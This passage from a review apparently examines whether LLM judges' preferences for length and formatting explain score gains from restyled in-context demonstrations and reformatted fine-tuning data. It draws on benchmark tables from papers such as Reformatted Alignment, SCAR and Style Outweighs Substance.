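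| Added demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B-v0.2, controlled win rate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (URIAL only) | 7.00 | 8.22 | 6.95 | 7.28 |
| One | 7.52 | 7.53 | 7.61 | 8.61 |
| Two | 7.47 | 7.78 | 7.77 | 8.16 |
| Three | 7.43 | 8.55 | 7.81 | 8.19 |

With one added demonstration, Mistral's MT-Bench score rose by 0.52 while its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate fell by 0.69 points. This difference is not enough to show that the MT-Bench gain came from length bias, because the search chose the demonstrations for their MT-Bench scores and never used AlpacaEval. The gain would probably have shrunk on new questions even with an unbiased judge.

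Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates can produce a sizeable gain by chance alone. If all the candidates were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 0.15, the top scorer would score about 0.38 above its true value. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for the search and GPT-4 for the final marks, which removes some of this luck. But the final marks came from the same 80 questions, so a demonstration that happened to suit those questions kept its advantage.

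Raw AlpacaEval win rates would help distinguish the two explanations. If Mistral's raw win rate had risen while the length-controlled rate fell, length would be the likely cause. If both had fallen, selection would be more likely. The paper reports neither the raw win rates nor the answer lengths.

Zhao and colleagues report a test that points towards selection. In a second search on Mistral, they added demonstrations from another dataset, Evol-Instruct, which raised the MT-Bench score by 0.62 on average over the three steps. When they used the same demonstrations with Mixtral 8x22B and a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, the average gain was only 0.09. If the demonstrations worked mainly by making answers longer, and the judge rewarded length, they should have raised these models' scores by more. The test covered only two other models, and Mixtral already scored 8.28 with URIAL, which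 left less room for improvement. Still, a large part of the original gain seems specific to the model used in the search.

The fall in Mistral's controlled win rate could also be due to chance. A win rate of 8% on 805 prompts has a margin of roughly ±1.9 points, and URIAL alone scored 8.22% in one of the paper's tables and 8.09% in another. The rise for Llama-3.1, from 7.28% to 8.61%, is larger but also inconclusive. So the table is weak evidence both that the gain survives on Llama-3.1 and that it doesn't survive on Mistral.

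### Random demonstrations

In an appendix to the same paper, Zhao and colleagues avoided the selection problem by drawing SkillMix examples at random, without any search. They measured length-controlled win rates and averaged them over three runs. The URIAL row comes from the main comparison.

| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.92 | 2.99 |
| URIAL's three | 8.22 | 7.28 |
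| One random example | 11.98 | 8.66 |
| Three random examples | 12.50 | 11.56 |
| Ten random examples | 14.86 | 15.11 |
| Fifty random examples | 13.80 | 15.49 |

Going from no demonstrations to three random ones roughly quadrupled the length-controlled win rate on both models, so a large gain clearly survives a length control here. However, the win rates are low, and nearly all the answers may have been much shorter than the references, in which case the controlled figure depends on extrapolation.

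URIAL's examples also help, but by about four points less than three random SkillMix examples on both models, a gap larger than the variation between runs. On MT-Bench, which has no length control, URIAL's examples did about as well as the random ones on Mistral. Neither result supports the idea that URIAL's style is unusually effective.

The SkillMix advantage may come partly from the judge. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers in the SkillMix examples that the paper prints, and AlpacaEval's judge is another version of the same model. A base model that copies GPT-4 Turbo's layout and phrasing might do well because the judge scores its own family's style higher. Controlling for length would not remove that advantage. Testing this would require a judge from another developer, or demonstrations with the same answers rewritten by another model.

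The table also has no row for plain demonstrations, so the difference between no demonstrations and three polished ones includes everything a demonstration teaches, such as answering the question and then stopping. Isolating the effect of restyling would require the same examples in plain form, which the four-arm design includes.

### How much the decoding settings contribute

Some of the improvement that researchers attribute to demonstrations may come from the decoding settings, which determine how the model picks each token. URIAL uses a temperature of zero, so the model always picks the most likely token, and a repetition penalty, which discourages loops by making the model less likely to reuse tokens.

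With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on MT-Bench's first turn without demonstrations and 7.00 with URIAL. Zhao and colleagues found that the base model's score depended heavily on the settings, especially temperature, while the fine-tuned version's score barely changed. On the second turn, URIAL was slightly worse than no demonstrations (5.55 against 5.68), perhaps because its examples contain only one turn.

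The demonstrations mattered much more on AlpacaEval, where URIAL nearly tripled Mistral's controlled win rate. The size of the gain therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the judge. It also depends on whether every condition used the same decoding settings. Lin and colleagues used the same settings for all their base-model prompts, so decoding doesn't explain URIAL's lead over plain demonstrations. If an experiment ran restyled demonstrations with careful settings and plain ones with a model's defaults, the measured effect of restyling would include the effect of the settings.

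### Shuffling the answers

Zhao and colleagues rearranged URIAL's three examples to test whether it matters that the demonstrations' answers match their questions. It wouldn't matter much if the judge rewarded only length and layout. The scores are for MT-Bench's first turn.

| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
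| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Good form alone was not enough to earn a high score. Moving each answer to the next question kept the same words, lists and friendly openings in the prompt, but lowered Mistral's score by 1.95 points and Llama's by 1.26. The models presumably learned to give answers that didn't fit the question, and the judge penalised them. Answers to other questions of the same kind, with a suitable style but the wrong content, produced no gain over using no demonstrations.

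Answers without their questions provided 89% of URIAL's gain on Mistral and 83% on Llama. The model seems to learn mainly from seeing what a good answer looks like, as long as nothing in the prompt leads it to ignore the question. This fits the view that demonstrations mostly supply form, but form can improve an answer's quality as well as its appearance. A base model that has seen complete, orderly answers may be more likely to stay on topic, which even a judge with no length or format bias would reward. The test can't show how much of URIAL's 0.47-point gain on Mistral came from such improvements, because the paper doesn't report how long or how heavily formatted the resulting answers were.

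## What survives for reformatted training data

Reformatting the answers a model is fine-tuned on also tends to raise judges' scores, though the published gains are modest. *Reformatted Alignment* applied its method, ReAlign, to five data sets. In two of the three general ones, the training answers did not get longer, so their length can't explain the gains there, but their formatting could. The best evidence of a real improvement comes from maths, where a program checks the answers and one model's accuracy rose by ten percentage points.

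### What ReAlign changes

ReAlign uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite answers to fit a layout for each kind of task, and adds search results for some tasks. For general questions, a language model first checks whether the layout suits the request. If it doesn't, the pipeline keeps the original answer. It also restores the original if the rewrite of a programming answer has lost the code.

GPT-3.5 writes two versions of each answer and the pipeline keeps the longer one, which could lengthen the data without improving it. The general data sets still changed little in length:

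| Data | Original length (tokens) | Reformatted length (tokens) | Answers rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Platypus | 224.9 | 206.9 | 28.5 |
| No Robots | 212.0 | 211.5 | 15.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 72.4 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | 130.6 | 327.7 | 100 |
| MATH | 243.7 | 375.4 | 100 |

Open-Platypus covers science and logic. Human annotators wrote No Robots, and an older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MATH competition problems. For the general sets, an answer counts as rewritten if roughly a fifth of its words changed.

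Most answers in the general sets changed little, so the averages understate how much the rest changed. If the mostly unchanged answers kept their exact length, the rewritten ones became about 63 tokens shorter in Open-Platypus, 3 shorter in No Robots and 23 longer in Alpaca.

### Judges' scores on general questions

The researchers fine-tuned two base models on the original and reformatted versions of each data set. GPT-4 judged the MT-Bench answers but was too expensive for AlpacaEval, so they used GPT-3.5 there. Auto-J also graded the AlpacaEval answers, one at a time.

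| Base model and data | Change in training length (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Auto-J score | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, Open-Platypus | -8 | 55.71 → 58.20 | 4.93 → 4.81 | 5.94 → 5.88 |
| Llama-2-13B, No Robots | 0 | 44.25 → 48.13 | 4.56 → 4.65 | 5.48 → 5.62 |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | +10 | 46.08 → 49.19 | 4.65 → 4.74 | 4.86 → 5.27 |
| Mistral-7B, Open-Platypus | -8 | 59.63 → 61.33 | 5.15 → 5.15 | 6.58 → 6.80 |
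| Mistral-7B, No Robots | 0 | 44.22 → 48.26 | 4.62 → 4.76 | 5.44 → 5.46 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | +10 | 51.24 → 52.67 | 4.77 → 4.82 | 5.66 → 5.76 |

The win rate rose in all six cases, by 2.8 points on average. The largest gains came from No Robots, where the training answers kept their length, so the gains don't follow the length of the training data. With 805 prompts, the difference between two win rates near 50% has a margin of error of about ±4.9 points if the verdicts are independent. None of the gains is convincing on its own, but a gain in all six cases is harder to attribute to chance.

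Length bias depends on the length of the fine-tuned models' own answers, which the results don't include. A model might learn to write longer answers even if the average length of the training answers stays the same. The one published pair of answers suggests a change in layout rather than length. Both versions of the model correctly answer $280 in about 100 words when asked for the total cost of some books, but the version trained on reformatted data adds headings and a numbered list.

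Even a mild format bias could explain gains of this size. The gain for Llama-2-13B on No Robots is 0.16 in log-odds, and GPT-4o's mild preference for markdown in *Judging the Judges* is 0.2. A judge like GPT-4o could therefore produce the whole gain if reformatting switched most of the model's answers from prose to markdown. GPT-3.5 and Auto-J are probably more biased, since an attractive layout easily swayed both in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

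A preference for formatting alone doesn't explain Auto-J's lower score for Llama-2-13B on Open-Platypus. Perhaps the shorter training answers led to shorter outputs, which Auto-J would score lower because of its strong length bias. Checking this would require the output lengths.

Another result suggests that the model was mostly learning a style. Reformatting only 5% of Alpaca's answers produced 67% of the improvement in average judge score that came from reformatting 29.9%. This would lengthen the average training answer by only about one token. The model seems to pick up style easily from a small share of the data, much as Zhang and colleagues found that a little biased data gave a reward model a format bias.

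### Readability and retrieved facts

The researchers also had people and GPT-4 compare answers on readability. Both favoured the models trained on reformatted data, but people declared more ties. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have judged surface format rather than content, while people read more carefully. If so, part of the readability gain in GPT-4's verdicts comes from format bias. People may also have declared ties because they didn't care much about the difference, in which case GPT-4 would still have overstated how much the layout mattered to them.

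Some of the improvement may come from the search results. The researchers removed parts of the pipeline in turn for Llama-2-13B on Open-Platypus:

| Training data | Average judge score | Knowledge tests (%) | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.18 | 39.65 | 5.1 |
| ReAlign | 6.24 | 41.35 | 5.5 |
| ReAlign without search results | 6.18 | 40.6 | 5.3 |
| ReAlign with forced rewriting | 6.17 | 39.8 | 5.6 |

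(GPT-4 gave the factuality scores out of ten, on 100 questions with known answers.)

Without search results, the average judge score fell back to its original level. At face value, none of the gain in judge score on this data set came from layout alone. Forced rewriting, which imposed a layout even where it didn't suit the request, also removed the gain. A judge that only rewarded formatting should have scored that version higher. But the differences are only 0.06 and 0.07 points, and retraining the same model could easily shift a score by that much. The scores for knowledge and factuality are slightly better evidence that the added facts helped.

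### Accuracy in maths

A judge's preferences can't inflate the maths results, because a program compares the last number in each answer with the correct one. The table gives accuracy before and after reformatting the training data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama-2-13B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 46.77 → 56.63 | 57.62 → 62.47 |
| GSM8K | MATH | 5.02 → 5.46 | 7.68 → 9.02 |
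| MATH | GSM8K | 14.48 → 25.17 | 28.35 → 38.21 |
| MATH | MATH | 6.14 → 7.14 | 13.18 → 15.30 |

Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons. Llama-2-13B gained 9.9 points on GSM8K. With about 1,000 test problems, the margin of error is roughly ±4.4 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance in which problems were chosen.

This margin doesn't include the uncertainty from training runs and settings. In a second table in the same paper, Mistral-7B scores 61.25% with the original GSM8K data and 68.16% with the reformatted data, both several points higher than in the first table. The gain is 4.9 points in the first table and 6.9 in the second.

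Layout can also affect how the scoring program marks an answer. ReAlign's maths layout ends with the result, where the program looks for it. GSM8K's original answers end with the result too, so this probably matters little for models trained on GSM8K. It could matter more for models trained on MATH, whose solutions are less uniform, and might account for part of those models' ten-point gains on GSM8K. To check this, a researcher could read a sample of the answers the program marked wrong and count how many contain the right result somewhere else.

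### Length against layout

Reformatting made GSM8K's training answers two and a half times as long, so length might explain the gain in accuracy. The researchers tested this by having GPT-3.5 add step-by-step explanations without the full layout. They also tried two variants of the layout, one separating the calculations from the text and one putting special markers around equations.

| GSM8K training answers | Length (tokens) | Llama-2-13B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
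|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131 | 46.77 | 61.25 |
| With explanations | 342 | 48.60 | 53.37 |
| ReAlign | 328 | 56.63 | 68.16 |
| ReAlign, separate calculations | – | 55.57 | 62.09 |
| ReAlign, marked equations | – | 57.01 | 63.61 |

The answers with explanations were the longest, but they raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy by only 1.8 points and lowered Mistral-7B's by 7.9, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports a compatible result for the reasoning models write when solving problems. When two solutions followed the same plan and differed only in length, the link between length and accuracy mostly disappeared, and elaborating or restating a point never distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

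The results on MATH are less clear. Llama-2-13B did slightly better with explanations (7.30%) than with ReAlign (7.14%), although the explained answers were shorter (294 tokens against 375). Mistral-7B did better with ReAlign (15.30%) than with explanations (13.94%).

The gain on GSM8K is harder to attribute to layout, because GPT-3.5 rewrote every solution and may have filled in missing steps or changed the reasoning. GPT-3.5 also wrote the explanations, so its involvement alone wasn't enough to produce the gain, but the two prompts may have led it to write different content. On Llama-2-13B, the three layouts scored within 1.5 points of each other, so the exact layout hardly mattered. The researchers conclude that layouts people find natural work best, but only Mistral-7B's results support this. On Llama-2-13B, the version with marked equations scored highest, although the researchers consider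 it less natural.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) suggests another explanation. In its experiments, rewritten training answers were closer to what the model would have written itself, which made fine-tuning more stable. Rewriting helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. If ReAlign works this way, the maths gain is real, but it comes from how well the answers suit the model rather than how readable they are.

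### Rewriting that keeps the meaning

ReAlign changes facts, steps and layout together. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating style by prompting chat models to rewrite human answers while keeping their meaning. The study used 407 examples from LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen questions and answers, and 944 coding examples from Stack Exchange. The chat models also answered the same questions from scratch.

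Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned on the LIMA answers, and its length-controlled win rate was measured with Llama 3 70B as the judge. CodeLlama-7B was fine-tuned on the coding answers, and its code was run on tests. GPT-4 graded the correctness of a sample of the training answers.

| Training answers | LIMA correctness | Controlled win rate (%) | Coding correctness | Code that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
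| Human | 4.14 | 1.93 | 3.70 | 26.56 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.70 | 29.82 |
| Rewritten by Llama-2-70B | 4.11 | 3.96 | 3.54 | 29.82 |
| Rewritten by Llama-2-13B | 3.89 | 3.77 | 2.68 | 26.61 |
| New, by Llama-2-13B | 3.48 | 6.22 | 1.70 | 26.42 |

Rewriting nearly doubled the length-controlled win rate whichever model did it, even though the rewritten answers were slightly less correct than the human ones. A gain from restyling training data can therefore remain after controlling for length. But the win rates are very low, so the controlled figures may rely heavily on extrapolation, and the control does not correct for markdown.

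The coding results show that some of this benefit is real. The code was scored by tests, not a judge, and code from the model trained on GPT-3.5's rewrites passed 3.3 points more often. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the rewritten answers are better training data because their style is more consistent than that of answers by many different people.

Llama-2-13B's new answers (last row) were the least correct, but the model trained on them had more than three times the win rate of the model trained on human answers when a judge read the outputs. On the coding tests, which were scored by running the code, training on Llama-2-13B's answers brought no improvement. Bad content cancelled the benefit of a consistent style on those tests, but apparently not with the judge. The comparison is indirect because the two experiments used different questions and base models.

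In other work, the rewriter's knowledge appears to matter more. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) used chat models to rewrite answers from the web, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on up to 6,400 of them. The AlpacaEval win rate was lower when a smaller or less well-trained model did the rewriting. The researchers suggest that a good rewriter needs considerable knowledge because it enriches the answers as well as structuring them. Another possible explanation is that a stronger rewriter writes in a style the judge prefers.

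Some researchers use reformatting to add content. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline like ReAlign as a way to expand concise answers into step-by-step ones grounded in retrieved documents. Data made this way has new content as well as a new format, so "reformatted" is an incomplete description of it.

### Raw and controlled win rates

Calculating how much of a gain survives a length control requires raw and controlled win rates for the same models. *Reformatted Alignment* reports only raw rates, and the comparison by Li and colleagues reports only controlled ones. *PIKA* (2025) reports both, but for data that language models wrote from scratch. It compares its own data, at several levels of question difficulty, with Magpie-Pro, an earlier synthetic data set. The table shows the changes in AlpacaEval win rates. A dash means the comparison lacks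 that rate.

| Comparison | Type of data | Raw change (points) | Controlled change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAlign against original, average of six | Rewritten | +2.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5's rewrites against LIMA's human answers | Rewritten | – | +1.7 |
| PIKA's expert questions against Magpie-Pro | New | +13.4 | +15.6 |
| PIKA's easiest questions against Magpie-Pro | New | -1.9 | +6.4 |
| PIKA's expert questions against its easiest | New | +15.4 | +9.2 |

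The last three rows show how much the surviving share depends on the comparison. The gain from expert questions over Magpie-Pro is slightly larger after controlling than before. Over PIKA's easiest questions, only 60% of the gain survives in points, or 52% in log-odds. The easiest questions give a lower raw win rate than Magpie-Pro but a higher controlled one, probably because the model's answers were shorter.

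None of these shares can be applied to ReAlign, because PIKA changes the questions, while reformatting keeps them and changes the answers. The two published win-rate gains for rewritten data in the table come from different judges, models and baselines, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake.

Results from preference training show why the missing rates matter. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) compared several training methods on a small Qwen model. Most raised the raw win rate, but many lowered the controlled one. Even the best method had a raw win rate of about 36% and a controlled rate of about 17%. If reformatted data had the same effect on output length, a raw gain of three points could easily disappear in the controlled rate.

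Longer outputs don't always win, though. *TACOS* (2025), which selects training examples from a refined version of Alpaca, reports average output lengths next to its raw win rates. Doubling the limit on output length often made answers longer but didn't necessarily raise the win rate. Long training answers can also be good. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) reports that, under well-chosen training settings, training on the longest answers in Alpaca arguably worked better than training on LIMA.

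Researchers still often neglect this problem. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), which studies training data for models that read images and text, says the effect of verbosity on measured quality "has been studied only in pieces".

### An early warning from imitation models

Another way to check a judge's verdict on training data is to test the trained model on questions with known answers. In an early example, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to copy ChatGPT by fine-tuning open models on conversations that users had shared online and on other collections of ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

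The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

Imitation training didn't improve the models' knowledge. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Training on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers instead raised accuracy to 22% and 27%. So imitation could teach content, but only when the training data covered the subject. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so using it as a second judge would not have exposed the problem.

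The fall in accuracy may overstate how much the models forgot. Natural Questions requires an exact match with a short answer, and a model trained on long conversations may give the right fact in the wrong form. Automatic scoring can therefore penalise a chatty style that a judge can reward. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests.

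### Judges against tests with right answers

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. They built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Its 152,380 items all have known answers, so the overall score doesn't depend on a judge's preference between two responses.

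The paper's abstract says that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of these qualities, but the paper reports weak to moderate correlations for eight leading models. HELM and LiveBench are collections of tests with right answers.

| Benchmarks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| HELM and LiveBench | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
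| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from about -0.4 to 0.9, which is consistent with either no relationship or a strong one.

Their experiments on the answers of a single model, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, are more informative. They altered the answers and measured how much the model's Arena-Hard score fell, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%. Making the answers concise lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. If shortening answers lowers the score that much, training data that leads a model to write longer ones could raise it a great deal.

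Bias doesn't explain all of the 63%, because the instructions for the concise version told GPT-4o mini to preserve the meaning but also to remove helpful tips and code comments, which some users would want. The factual errors were also easy to overlook. The published example has one wrong line about data formats in a plan of more than twenty steps and suggestions.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to score each answer on five criteria. Across models, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The judges were instructed to treat a conversational tone as good style and to penalise long or unnecessary lists, so the high correlation doesn't show that they favoured lists. They may have given a high style score to whichever answer they preferred overall.

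The most relevant results for training data compare Llama-3-8B models after fine-tuning on two data sets, Tulu and Magpie, and again after DPO:

| Training | World knowledge (%) | Instruction following (%) | Safety (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

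Before DPO, the Tulu model did better on the tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, but the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score was four times as high. The polished style of Magpie's data, which an aligned language model wrote, plausibly explains the higher score, although the two datasets also contain different questions. DPO then more than doubled both models' Arena-Hard scores, while their world knowledge scores fell slightly. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error, and only the Magpie model's safety score improved much. A judge's score can therefore rise sharply while scores on tests with right answers barely improve or fall slightly.

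Benchmark scores also depend on format. When Feuer and colleagues ran one Mistral model with the wrong chat template (the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's), its average score on LiveBench fell from 14.1 to 3.8. A researcher who compares models before and after reformatting has to give each one the template it was trained with. Otherwise, the scores may reflect a template mismatch rather than the effect of reformatting.

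The amount of data and the variety of its questions were the strongest predictors of SOS-Bench scores during fine-tuning, ahead of the curation method. Arena-Hard did not follow this pattern. Reformatting changes neither the number of questions nor their variety, so on this evidence it should do little for general knowledge. ReAlign's results mostly agree, with small effects on two knowledge-heavy benchmarks. The average for Open-Platypus rose by 1.7 points, and by just under one point without the search results. The exception is a large gain on GSM8K, which covers a narrow subject where the training answers spell out the reasoning that the test requires.
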